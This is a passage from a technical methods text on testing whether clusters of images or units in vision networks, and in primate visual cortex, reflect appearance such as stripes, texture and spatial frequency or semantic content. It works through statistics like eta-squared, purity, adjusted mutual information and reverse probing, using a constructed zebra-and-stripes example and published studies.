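Gram matrices also leave out much of what people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) used 12 networks to compute Gram matrices for 5,640 photographs that people had sorted under 47 texture words, such as "striped". They clustered the matrices into 47 groups and measured how much a photograph's group revealed about its word. A perfect match would give 5.5 bits, and the best layer of any network gave about 2.7. Agreement mostly rose with layer depth. Deeper layers may describe texture more as people see it, but recognising objects could also raise agreement, because some of the words go with particular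 things, as "scaly" does with reptiles and fish. For a cluster whose meaning is in dispute, the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics are the safer choice, supplemented at most by Gram matrices from the first layers.

### Testing whether the members of an image cluster are alike

For a descriptor with value xᵢ for image i, the share of variance that lies between clusters is

η² = Σ_c n_c (x̄_c − x̄)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

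where n_c and x̄_c are the size and mean of cluster c and x̄ is the overall mean. It is 0 if all clusters have the same mean and 1 if every image equals its cluster's mean. For a vector such as a colour histogram, squared distances replace the squared differences.

The share of variance explained, η², depends heavily on cluster size. Dividing the constructed pool into the 200 cluster members and the other 9,800 patches gives an η² of only 0.24 for orientation concentration, despite the gap of four SDs, because the cluster is 2% of the pool and most of the variance lies among the other patches. Comparing the 200 members with a random 200 of the other patches would give an η² of about 0.84. Both values are correct, but readers need the group sizes to interpret them.

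A second test is to train a classifier to separate members from non-members using only their descriptors, which allows weak descriptors to combine. The researcher scores it on photographs not used in training, again keeping patches from one photograph together. Plain accuracy is useless here because labelling every patch "not a member" would be right 98% of the time. A better score is the probability that a random member ranks above a random non-member. For orientation concentration, this would be 0.999 if both distributions are bell-shaped. Even so, a cut-off at 0.50 would catch 195 of the 200 members along with about 61 other patches. Those 61 look like members, so something other than low concentration must keep them out of the cluster.

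A permutation test checks whether such results could arise by chance. The researcher shuffles the cluster labels B times, recomputes η² each time, and counts the m shuffles that match or exceed the real value. The p-value is (1 + m)/(1 + B). At the usual 5% threshold, about 32 of the 641 texture statistics will pass by chance. To correct for this, the researcher records the largest η² across all descriptors in each shuffle and accepts only real values that exceed 95% of those maxima. This works best when the descriptors share a scale and length, because the chance distribution of η² differs between a long vector and a single number.

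A small p-value is almost guaranteed in these tests. Activations are computed from pixels, so images with similar activations tend to have similar pixels, whatever the network has learned. With 10,000 patches, even a gap of 0.02 in orientation concentration would usually be statistically significant. The size of the effect is more informative, especially when compared with the effect a simpler system would produce.

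### Comparing units by their responses to gratings

Unit clusters need a different test, because a unit has no colour or texture of its own. The researcher can show the network gratings (evenly spaced light and dark bars) at perhaps 12 orientations and six spatial frequencies, with four bar positions for each combination. Averaging each unit's responses over the four positions gives a profile of 72 numbers. If the profiles within a cluster are more strongly correlated than those within random groups of the same size, the cluster's units share tuning to orientation and frequency. If the units were clustered by their responses to photographs, the gratings also provide new data for testing the clusters.

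Gorton's allowance for rotation also helps here. Suppose one unit responds to gratings at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° with 8, 2, 0 and 2, and another with 0, 2, 8 and 2. Their correlation is −0.78, but rotating one profile by 90° makes them identical. Reporting the correlation both with and without the best rotation distinguishes a cluster of units that all respond most to vertical stripes from a cluster of units that respond most to stripes at different orientations.

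Many units in late layers barely respond to gratings, so their flat tuning profiles are not very informative. Tuning can instead be estimated from photographs, which avoids unnatural images. In their study of low-level tuning in the brain, Henderson and colleagues modelled the response of each small volume of cortex as a weighted sum of Gabor outputs from one region of the picture, and tested the model on held-out images. The same regression works for a network's units, with the weights as the tuning profile. But orientation correlates with content in photographs, so a unit that responds only to buildings would appear to prefer vertical edges, an ambiguity that gratings remove.

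### Simple-filter and untrained-network baselines

The most useful comparison is with a baseline of simple image features that involve no learning about objects. The researcher clusters the same images with the same algorithm and the same k, but replaces the network's activations with Gabor energies and colour histograms. The adjusted Rand index then measures how closely the resulting partition matches the original. Its practical ceiling is the agreement between repeated clustering runs on the network's own activations. If those runs agree at only 0.6, a baseline score of 0.5 means that the simple features recover nearly all of the reproducible structure.

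For a single cluster, the overlap measure from the stability checks works better. In the constructed example, the cut-off of 0.50 on orientation concentration selects 256 patches, 195 of which are in the cluster, so the overlap is 195/261, or 0.75. This overstates how well the baseline performs, because the cut-off was chosen using knowledge of the cluster. Clustering the filter outputs without that knowledge is a fairer test.

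*Explaining the Implicit Neural Canvas* (Padmanabhan, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2024) shows why several groupings should be compared. The researchers studied networks trained to store a single image or video, and measured how much each neuron contributed to each pixel. They then grouped the pixels by object, colour, Gabor output and grid position, and measured how unevenly each neuron's contribution was spread across the groups, adjusting for their areas. The object, colour and Gabor groupings all scored high, and only the grid scored low. The object score was surprisingly high and would have suggested that the neurons represent objects if it had been the only one measured. From the full comparison, the researchers concluded that the networks had learned a combination of colour and edge features and lacked high-level object semantics.

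An untrained network of the same design provides a second baseline. Any part of the partition that it doesn't reproduce depends on training but need not be semantic. It could, for example, be a cluster of features that learned to respond to stripes. Laskar and colleagues measured each unit's preference for textures over matched noise as the difference between its two responses divided by their sum. In the second layer, this averaged 0.18 with trained weights, 0.05 when they randomised that layer, and 0.01 when they randomised the first layer as well. Sensitivity to texture therefore came almost entirely from training, even though it is a low-level property. Gatys and colleagues likewise found that texture synthesis failed with random weights.

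### Scenes clustered by orientation and frequency

One can also reverse the procedure by forming clusters from the descriptors and then testing whether the system responds to them differently. Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017) did this with the human brain in *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*. Starting from the descriptors avoids building object categories into the experiment. In earlier work from the same group, *Low-Level Image Properties of Visual Objects Predict Patterns of Neural Response*, Rice, Watson and colleagues had started from object categories and asked whether selectivity for them reflected low-level features common to each category's images.

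Watson and colleagues computed GIST for over 100,000 greyscale scenes and kept 20 principal components, which explained 70% of the variance. They then ran k-means with k = 10, which suited the available scanner time. From each cluster they took the 24 images nearest the centre and equalised their brightness and contrast. The clusters did not follow the usual scene categories. One consisted of images with a strong horizontal band across the middle, many showing horizons but some showing interiors.

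Twenty people then viewed the images during brain scans. The clusters evoked distinct patterns of activity in the parahippocampal place area, the scene-selective region that Rajimehr and colleagues had found to respond more to high spatial frequencies than to low ones. Clusters with more similar GIST descriptors also evoked more similar patterns there (r = 0.44 across the 45 pairs of clusters). Similarity in the objects shown did not significantly predict how similar the patterns were (r = 0.28). The clusters also evoked distinct patterns in a second scene-selective region, but GIST similarity did not predict how similar those patterns were. Activity in a third region did not distinguish the clusters.

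So groups that cut across categories can produce distinct responses in a region known for its response to scenes. The study gives weaker support for the idea that appearance matters more there than content, because with 45 pairs, correlations of 0.44 and 0.28 could easily differ by chance. The clusters also differed considerably in the objects they contained, even though the researchers used no object labels to make them. When the researchers skipped a step that subtracts the average response at each point in the brain, none of their models predicted the patterns in any region. They accept that another descriptor might have produced other clusters, and they do not claim to have explained away earlier semantic findings.

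They also asked people to sort the scenes into piles by similarity. Object content predicted the piles well (r = 0.69), and adding GIST did not significantly improve the prediction. People and the place area seem to have organised the same pictures differently, so the meaning a person readily sees in a network's cluster may not explain why the cluster formed.

### Frequency information across layers

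Members of a cluster can be grouped by spatial frequency only if the layer carries information about it. Kitessa and Zhao measured this in two CLIP models and DINOv2, using 10,000 images each from ImageNet and COCO. For each of 12 spatial-frequency bands, they trained a linear model on 80% of the images to predict the band's share of power from a layer's activation vector. They then measured the correlation between predicted and true values on the remaining 20%. The average correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 at the first stage and 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle of the network. By the last layer, it had fallen 17% to 27%, to between 0.52 and 0.63.

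These figures rise early and fall later, which does not fit the common view that low-level information declines from the first layer onwards. Part of the early rise may come from averaging the first stage's outputs over each image. That stage applies only linear filters, so light and dark cancel out in the average, whereas power depends on squared values, which do not cancel. The later fall is harder to explain this way. The choice of summary also mattered in DINOv2, where the correlation on ImageNet was 0.60 for averaged patch vectors from the last layer and 0.51 for the summary token. Clusters of whole images may therefore reflect frequency less when they use the token.

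The finding makes a shared spectrum unsurprising in a late-layer cluster, but it doesn't show that the spectrum caused the cluster to form. Clustering depends on the distances between activation vectors, and a linear model can predict frequency from a direction that contributes almost nothing to those distances. The study also did not intervene on the networks, and because it used greyscale images and pooled all orientations, it doesn't show whether a layer carries colour or the direction of stripes.

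### What the stripe measurement leaves open

The constructed cluster passes every test here that can be run with its numbers. Concentration has an SD of only 0.06 across all 200 members, so the average for the 90 zebra patches can differ from the average for the other 110 by at most 0.12. Both averages must therefore be far above the 0.30 of the rest of the pool, which means the shirts, crossings and blinds share the striped look.

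High orientation concentration could still be a by-product of meaning. A network that grouped images only because they show zebras would also produce a group with high orientation concentration, because zebras are striped. Finding other objects in the group, such as road crossings and shirts, makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A network trained on captions might place road crossings near zebras partly because English captions often call them zebra crossings, and it might place shirts there because captions describe them as "zebra print". Testing whether zebras are over-represented in the group requires a separate measurement.

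Null results are at least as easy to misread. Suppose the researcher had described the same cluster by its colour histogram, its spectral slope and its average energy at each orientation. Shirts and crossings come in different colours and sizes, and if the stripes run in all directions, the average energy is about equal at every angle. All three descriptors could show nothing distinctive, and the cluster would look semantic because none of them measures how strongly the energy within each image is concentrated at one orientation.

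Watson and colleagues examined the primary visual cortex as a control. This region is the first cortical stage of vision, and its cells respond to local edges. GIST predicted its patterns well (r = 0.61), but the objects in the scenes still predicted them after the researchers controlled for GIST (r = 0.41). Few neuroscientists would conclude that this region represents object categories. The object measure recorded how much of each picture was sky, building and so on, and it probably captured visual differences that GIST missed.

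One safeguard is to test the descriptors on a group known to share the property being measured. The texture collection that de Paolis and colleagues used has 120 photographs that people labelled "striped". If a set of descriptors can't distinguish those from the other 5,520, then finding nothing in the constructed cluster with the same descriptors would not be evidence against stripes.

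## Measuring shared semantic content

The members of a striped cluster may also show the same kind of thing. To check, the researcher needs a record of what each image shows and a way to compare the cluster with the rest of the pool. The record can come from labels, captions or another network.

### Enrichment

The simplest measure is enrichment, a label's share of the cluster divided by its share of the pool. Zebras make up 45% of the constructed cluster and 1% of the pool, so their enrichment is 45-fold. The cluster contains 90 of the pool's 100 zebras, while a random draw of 200 patches would contain two on average.

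Those figures would be the same whatever the other 110 patches showed, so they aren't enough to show that the cluster is semantic, although most people would accept it as semantic on that basis. If those patches showed horses, giraffes and antelopes, the cluster would look like one of grazing animals. They actually show shirts, road crossings and window blinds, all of them striped. The label "zebra" doesn't explain why the network put any of these in the cluster, so anyone who uses it has to treat 55% of the members as mistakes.

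Enrichment is also unreliable for rare labels. If the pool contains a single umbrella and it lands in the cluster, umbrellas make up 0.5% of the cluster and 0.01% of the pool, a 50-fold enrichment that is higher than the figure for zebras. A search through hundreds of labels will turn up many such flukes, so labels are better ranked by how improbable their counts would be by chance. A single umbrella has a 1 in 50 chance of landing in the cluster, while 90 zebras would almost never land there by chance.

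### Purity

Purity covers all the clusters at once. The researcher gives each cluster its most common label and finds the share of images whose own label matches:

purity = (1/N) Σ_c max_l n_cl

Here n_cl is the number of images in cluster c with label l, and N is the total number of images. The constructed cluster on its own has a purity of 0.45. If annotators had recorded only whether a patch showed an animal or a man-made thing, the cluster's purity would be 0.55 and its label would be "man-made thing". If they had labelled only the animals, a researcher who dropped the unlabelled patches would report a purity of 1.

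Labels can also fail to show why images cluster together, even when every image is labelled. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (Nguyen and Kornblith, 2023) describes earlier work on chest X-rays in which k-means revealed a large group of patients with chest drains among those labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors insert these drains to treat the condition. A purity score based on diagnoses would make this group look like a disease cluster even if the network was detecting only the drain.

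Purity rises as the number of clusters grows, and it reaches 1 when every image has its own cluster. Splitting the constructed cluster into its four kinds of thing would raise its purity from 0.45 to 1. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,384 k-means clusters with 16,384 SAE units on patches from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It scored each cluster or unit by the purity of its top 16 patches, which averaged 0.795 for k-means and 0.748 for the SAE.

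They also measured coverage, the share of labelled classes that at least one cluster or unit picked out reasonably well. Coverage was 2.6% for k-means and 26.4% for the SAE. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads. Part of the gap is inherent to k-means, which assigns each patch to only one of its many clusters and so splits a common class into fragments. The same splitting makes its purity high, so purity should be reported together with coverage.

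### Adjusted mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing an image's label reduces uncertainty about its cluster. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance:

AMI = (I − E) / ((H(C) + H(L))/2 − E)

H(C) is the entropy of the clusters, the average number of bits needed to state which cluster an image is in, and H(L) is the entropy of the labels. I is the mutual information between the clusters and the labels, and E is the average value of I after shuffling the labels. The score is 1 when the clusters match the labels perfectly and about 0 when they match only as well as chance.

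Suppose one cluster holds two shirts and a zebra, and another holds three zebras. Purity is 5/6, or 0.83, but labelling all six patches "zebra" would already be right for four of them, or 0.67. Here H(C) is 1 bit, H(L) is 0.92, I is 0.46 and E is 0.18, so the AMI is 0.28/0.78, or 0.36. If each patch had its own cluster, purity would be 1 and AMI would be 0, because shuffling the labels would not change I.

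Two sets of clusters can have the same moderate AMI with the labels but group the images differently. Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same kind of network several times and clustered the images in each layer. The runs had nearly the same AMI with the labels, but the adjusted Rand index between their clusters was low in most layers. The cluster assignments of many images therefore depended on something other than the labels.

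### Distance in a category tree

Purity and AMI treat every wrong label the same, so in a cluster of zebras, a horse counts the same as a window blind. A category tree can measure how different the labels are. The researcher counts the links between two labels through their nearest shared ancestor, averages this over all pairs of members, and compares the result with the average for random pairs from the pool. A cluster with equal numbers of zebras, horses and donkeys has a purity of only 0.33, but its members are close together in the tree.

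The constructed cluster has 19,900 pairs of patches. In 31% of pairs, both patches show the same kind of thing. Another 19% show two different man-made things, and the remaining 50% show a zebra and something man-made. Half the pairs therefore combine things that are far apart in most category trees. This was not apparent from the 45-fold enrichment.

Measured semantic similarity depends on who built the category hierarchy and why. Nguyen and Kornblith note that WordNet, the word hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its classes, puts "umbrella" and "roof" together under "covering". They used BREEDS, a revised hierarchy that groups categories only if they share some visual information. This suits object recognition, but it is a problem for researchers trying to separate meaning from appearance, because appearance already helps determine the groups.

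Even an ordinary tree has this problem to some extent, because neighbouring categories tend to look alike. Nguyen and Kornblith trained networks on 13 broad classes, each made up of four ImageNet classes whose labels were hidden from the networks. The hidden classes were hard to recover by clustering when the broad classes were natural groups. Clustering recovered them much better when the researchers assigned them to broad classes at random. The researchers suggest that a network can recognise a natural group by features its members share, but must learn separate features for each hidden class in a random group.

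A network's clusters can match human categories because members of a category look alike. Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, trained a network without labels on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 categories in 20 broader groups. They measured how often a simple classifier, working from the network's activations, confused each pair of categories, then clustered the categories by these errors and compared the clusters with the 20 groups. They conclude that the network's organisation closely resembles human semantics. But one group, "large carnivores", contains bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. These share fur and a four-legged outline, so a network that represented only appearance would also tend to confuse them.

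### Human-written captions

Captions can record things that label sets often omit, such as what a person is doing. COCO, for example, has several human-written captions for each photograph. The researcher turns each caption into a vector with a language model and computes the average cosine similarity between captions of different cluster members. The researcher then compares this average with the average for random pairs from the pool.

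The language model should be trained only on text. CLIP's text encoder was trained to match captions to images, so it could place two captions close together because the scenes they describe look alike. Human captions are also preferable to machine-written ones, since a captioning model processes the image with a vision network that may share the biases of the network under study.

Captions still mention appearance. "A man in a striped shirt" and "a striped awning over a shop" are similar partly because both contain "striped". Comparing the captions again after deleting words for colours, patterns and materials shows how much of the similarity depends on those words. Captions also describe whole photographs, so they suit clusters of images better than clusters of patches. A patch of striped cloth might come from a photograph captioned as a birthday party.

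### Quantized reverse probing

The usual way to test whether a network represents a concept is to train a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the concept from the activation vector. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did the opposite. They clustered the activation vectors with k-means, which is the "quantized" part, and trained a linear classifier to predict an image's cluster from a list of the concepts in the image. The score is the mutual information between clusters and concepts:

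I(C; y) = H(C) − H(C | y)

Here y is a list of zeros and ones showing which concepts are present, and H(C | y) is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains when y is known. H(C | y) can't be computed directly because most combinations of concepts are too rare. But apart from sampling error, the classifier's average log loss on held-out images can't be lower than H(C | y), so H(C) minus the loss is a cautious estimate of the information. With four equally large clusters, H(C) is 2 bits. If the classifier always gives the correct cluster a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, and the concepts remove at least half the uncertainty.

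Reverse probing handles combinations of attributes better than ordinary probing. Laina and colleagues describe a toy case with red and blue squares and circles, in which each of the four combinations forms a tight cluster. The clusters can be arranged so that no straight line separates red from blue, and a linear probe for colour then does no better than chance. Reverse probing still works because "red" and "square" together predict one cluster.

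The same calculation works for a single cluster. In the constructed pool, the uncertainty about whether a patch belongs to the striped cluster is 0.141 bits. Knowing whether the patch shows a zebra removes 0.050 bits (35%) of that uncertainty, and knowing whether its orientation concentration is above 0.50 removes 81%. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the descriptions were chosen after looking at the cluster. They also overlap, since nearly all zebras are striped, so adding them would count the shared information twice.

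For their main comparison, Laina and colleagues used networks trained without labels to cluster ImageNet photographs into 1,000 groups. They fixed the number of clusters because mutual information rises as clusters are added. They combined ImageNet's labels with concepts that other networks had assigned automatically, including objects, scenes, materials such as wood or brick, 47 texture words such as "striped", and 11 colours. The table gives results for seven convolutional networks, all ResNet-50s. The first column of numbers shows the normalised mutual information, out of 100, with ImageNet labels alone. The other columns show how it changes when one group of concepts is added to those labels.

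| Network | ImageNet labels | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures and colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 |
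| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 |

Texture and colour concepts added about one point for MoCo-v1 and almost nothing for the networks whose clusters best matched the labels. Laina and colleagues conclude that better-performing networks rely less on low-level concepts. The drop for MoCo-v3 must come from fitting the classifier to a limited sample, because extra information never increases true uncertainty. The other differences of a few tenths are therefore too small to interpret.

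I think the table supports a narrower conclusion than theirs.

The texture words are added only after the object label, and "zebra" already implies stripes. A network that grouped photographs purely by texture would therefore still get a high score from the labels wherever classes have typical textures. Adding textures and colours first and labels afterwards would show how much the labels contribute beyond appearance. The descriptions of appearance were also crude, with only one texture word per photograph. The materials category, which added about two points for most of the networks, may have captured some visual information too, since wood and brick have characteristic looks.

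The link between concepts and clusters also seems to depend on how ImageNet's photographs typically look. Laina and colleagues applied probes trained on ImageNet to ObjectNet, a test set designed to control for such biases. MoCo-v2's score fell from 60.1 to 26.7, and the scores of the other five networks they tested fell by similar amounts. If concepts alone determined the clusters, the same concepts should have predicted the same clusters on both datasets. However, the automatic labels were probably also less accurate on ObjectNet, which would explain part of the drop.

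These networks date from 2021 or earlier, and the ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Several later studies score single units or directions instead of whole networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used k-means to find directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and compared them with single neurons. They tested whether the images that most excite a direction help to predict which of two other images excites it more, judging similarity by average colour, a learned perceptual measure, or shared class label. The k-means directions did better than neurons on all three measures, with the largest improvement for colour and the smallest for labels. Measuring only labels would therefore have missed most of the improvement.

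### Scores based on image embeddings

Labels are expensive, so many researchers use another network's activation vectors, or embeddings, to judge whether images belong together. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score of this kind for monosemanticity, the degree to which a unit responds to only one thing. It averages the cosine similarity between images, giving more weight to pairs that both excite the unit:

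MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the unit's response to image n, rescaled between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images n and m. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but a unit that fires on few images could then never reach the reported scores of 0.9 and above. For three images with responses 1, 1 and 0.2, and similarities of 0.8 between the first two and 0.1 for the other pairs, the score is 0.84/1.4, or 0.6.

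The same work tested the score against human judgement, with 1,000 questions answered by 71 people. They chose the more monosemantic of two image sets, and their choices agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the scores were far apart but only 55.7%, close to guessing, when they differed by less than 0.1. This supports the score as a measure of coherence, but it doesn't show that the coherence is semantic, because people can also pick out the more uniform set by its appearance. For example, one of the highest-scoring units responded to close-ups of koalas, which share both a subject and a similar appearance.

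Similarity scores depend heavily on the choice of embedding. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (which also learns from images and text), and 0.07 in DINOv3. CLIP's vectors all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated images look close. Monosemanticity scores followed the same order, with CLIP's consistently the highest. A cluster with an average similarity of 0.55 would be far above average in DINOv3 but barely above it in CLIP, so the score needs to be compared with that of random pairs from the same pool.

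Closeness in CLIP can reflect low-level properties such as colour, even after subtracting the background level of similarity. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP could often match an object to the right colour word, but tended to give the background's colour when the object was black, white or grey. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found SAE units in CLIP for blond hair, for land and water backgrounds, and for images containing text. Two photographs can therefore be close in CLIP because both have blue backgrounds. A researcher could test how much texture contributes by measuring the CLIP similarity of different objects with the same pattern.

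Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no outside embedding. For each image, they list the SAE units with above-average responses. The similarity of two images is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so lists of four and three units with two in common give 2/5, or 0.4. A unit's score is the average similarity over pairs of images that activate it. For DINOv3, this score correlated above 0.75 with the embedding-based score in 16 of 18 set-ups. It was also low for a unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, although that unit's embedding-based score was higher than that of a more coherent unit.

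This removes the bias of an outside network, but it measures similarity using the units of the network under study. If many of those units respond to stripes, edges and contrast, then striped shirts and zebras will have similar lists, and a stripe unit will get a high monosemanticity score even though it is purely low-level.

### Automatic names

Naming tools assign a word or phrase to a unit or cluster, and their output depends on the vocabulary available. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compares several. Network Dissection matches the places where a unit fires to image regions that annotators have labelled from a fixed set of concepts. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose from a word list that the user supplies, so gaps in the list and CLIP's sensitivity to colour both affect its labels. MILAN is a captioning model trained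 on human descriptions of units.

Describe-and-Dissect captions each of the images that most activate a unit, then asks GPT-3.5, a language model, to summarise what the captions have in common. It generates new images from the candidate names to help choose among them. In a crowdsourced study, people picked its description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest rival's. But people who see only a unit's top images can judge only whether a name fits those images, not whether the named property makes the unit respond.

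Bai and colleagues also observe that MILAN tends to produce lower-level descriptions than their tool does for the same units. They present this as a weakness of MILAN, and it may be, but it means that the level of a description depends partly on the tool. A captioning model usually mentions the main object first, so a summary of its captions will probably be an object name. For a unit that responds to fur, the captions would mention dogs, cats and bears, and the summary might well be "furry animals".

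Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, raise the same concern about SAE units in CLIP. A unit labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to the texture of its fur. They give this as a reason for their study but don't measure how often it happens. Instead, they measure how far a unit's pattern of activity moves across the image when the crop shifts by one patch. This separates units that depend on local content from those that depend on wider context. It can't show whether a unit responds to fur texture or to dogs, because a patch of fur and a dog's nose are both local.

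A researcher can judge a cluster's name more easily by treating it as a rule and measuring how well it predicts membership. The vocabulary should include words for textures, colours and shapes as well as objects, and the test should use images that weren't given to the naming tool. In the constructed example, a tool with a list of animals would return "zebra", which fits 90 of the 200 members and ten patches outside the cluster, while one with a list of textures would return "striped", which fits all 200 members but also about 61 patches outside.

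## Separating appearance from meaning when they go together

The constructed cluster now has two good descriptions. It contains 90 of the pool's 100 zebra patches, and almost every member has its energy concentrated in one orientation. These were measured separately, so the results don't show how much either description adds once the other is taken into account. To find out, a researcher has to test both explanations together on the same clusters.

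### Rival categories for the same clusters

Baldassi and colleagues did this in monkeys, and their analysis is worth copying. They recorded 94 neurons in inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's visual pathway for objects, while two monkeys watched 213 greyscale pictures at five per second. They represented each picture as a vector of 94 firing rates, rescaled so that every neuron counted equally. They then used k-means to sort the pictures into 15 clusters, a number they chose with two standard statistical criteria.

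They compared these clusters with three sets of categories. The 11 semantic categories were four-limbed animals, birds, faces, fishes, insects, sea invertebrates, trees, vehicles, tools, musical instruments and buildings. The 15 shape categories came from running k-means on the 24,451 outputs of an object-recognition model that compares a picture with stored image fragments at many positions and sizes. Each of the eight low-level categories held the 15 pictures with the highest or lowest luminance, contrast, area or aspect ratio. All the objects had the same overall diameter, so "area" separates bulky objects from thin ones.

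For a cluster and a category with n pictures in common, the score was

overlap = ½ (n / size of category + n / size of cluster)

In the constructed pool, the overlap between the cluster and the zebras is ½ (90/100 + 90/200), or 0.68. If a patch counts as striped when its orientation concentration is above 0.50, the pool has 250 striped patches, slightly fewer than the 256 estimated earlier from bell-shaped distributions. The cluster contains 195 of them, and its other five patches have visible stripes but fall just below the cut-off. Its overlap with the striped patches is 0.88. A random set of 200 patches would have an overlap of about 0.02 with each group, so both overlaps would be significant in a permutation test, and the test couldn't be used to choose between them.

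Because k-means gives slightly different clusters each time, Baldassi and colleagues ran it 1,000 times. On average, about four of the 15 clusters matched a semantic category, five matched a shape category and three matched a low-level category. More than half of the clusters that matched a semantic category also matched a visual one.

Faces were one such case. In the run that Baldassi and colleagues describe in detail, the faces were only part of a cluster that also matched the round objects and the objects of large area. Fishes likewise sat in a larger group of horizontally elongated things. Whenever a cluster matched both a visual and a semantic category, it overlapped more with the visual one. Baldassi and colleagues concluded that the pictures in the cluster with the faces were grouped together because they were round rather than because they showed faces.

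The faces sat among other round objects, which is good evidence that the neurons grouped the pictures by shape. If they had grouped them because they showed faces, we would not expect the other round objects in the cluster, just as we would not expect shirts and blinds in a cluster based on zebras. The comparison of overlap sizes is less convincing. The shape categories came from k-means with the same k as the clusters, so both averaged about 14 pictures. A semantic category of seven pictures that fell entirely inside a cluster of 14 could score no higher than 0.75. There were also 23 visual categories and only 11 semantic ones, so there were more chances for a visual category to fit a cluster well.

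The clusters of birds and four-limbed animals matched semantic categories but no visual ones. To check this, Baldassi and colleagues tried another clustering method, which links neighbouring pictures into trees and so allows long or irregular clusters. The four-limbed animals still formed a compact group, but the birds were scattered among other things. The tree with the four-limbed animals also contained four-legged grand pianos and four-wheeled cars, so they suspect that the group shares a visual property their measures missed, though they leave open the possibility that the neurons had learned to associate animals of different shapes.

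### Near-identical pictures in the significance test

The picture set contained at least two examples of nearly everything, such as two hats, two accordions and five human faces, which Baldassi and colleagues call twins. Like other near-duplicates, twins usually fall in the same category under every hypothesis. A permutation test that shuffles pictures individually separates the twins, so it underestimates the overlap expected by chance and makes the real overlap look more impressive than it is.

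The researchers therefore shuffled each set of twins as a block. This raised the p-value from 0.0007 to 0.074 for the fishes and from 0.0003 to 0.105 for the birds. The table shows how many categories matched part of a tree at the 5% level, after correction for the number of tests.

| Categories | Pictures shuffled singly | Twins shuffled together |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (11) | 6 | 1 |
| Shape (15) | 7 | 2 |
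| Low-level (8) | 4 | 1 |

The semantic category that survived was four-limbed animals. These counts don't favour appearance over meaning, because twins also inflated the visual matches and about a tenth of each set survived. Without the correction, two semantic, four shape and four low-level categories pass, which favours appearance somewhat more. The better evidence for the researchers' conclusion is still that most of the semantic groups were within larger groups of similar-looking things.

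### Removing the shared looks from each category

Baldassi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recognise each category from the neurons' responses. With the full categories, the classifiers performed above chance for all 11 semantic categories, 13 of the 15 shape categories and all eight low-level ones. This result is weak evidence of what the neurons represent, because a classifier trained on one accordion could recognise its twin by appearance or by meaning.

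They then pruned the categories so that no two pictures in a semantic category shared a shape or low-level category, and no two pictures in a shape or low-level category shared a semantic one. They also kept only one picture from each set of twins. After pruning, the classifiers could still distinguish animate from inanimate objects, but among the narrower semantic categories they beat chance only for birds, four-limbed animals and insects. They also beat chance for five shape and six low-level categories, but of these, only round objects remained above chance after correction for multiple tests.

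Pruning removes much of the confounding but also much of the data. Sometimes too few fish pictures were left to test, and results for faces fell to chance when the category could contain only faces of dissimilar shape. A failure after pruning is therefore weak evidence that a category is absent.

The animate–inanimate result also shows that neurons can carry information that their clusters do not reflect. When the researchers set k to 2, the proportions of animate objects in the two clusters differed by only about 7 percentage points, no more than expected by chance.

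### The opposing findings in monkeys and humans

Two earlier studies had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007), in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, found that responses to animate and inanimate objects formed distinct clusters in monkey inferotemporal cortex. The animate cluster divided into bodies, hands and faces, and the faces divided into primate and non-primate faces. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed the same pictures to monkeys and humans and found matching category clusters in both. According to MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, neither early visual cortex nor low-level computational models produced such clusters.

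Baldassi and colleagues list several differences that could explain the conflict. The table compares their study with the 2007 one.

| | Kiani and colleagues | Baldassi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,084, in colour | 213, in greyscale |
| Neurons | 674, including unresponsive ones | 94, each responsive to at least one picture |
| Region sampled | Larger, possibly including face-selective patches | Smaller, with no neuron sharply tuned to faces |
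| Near-identical pictures in the significance test | Apparently shuffled singly | Shuffled together |

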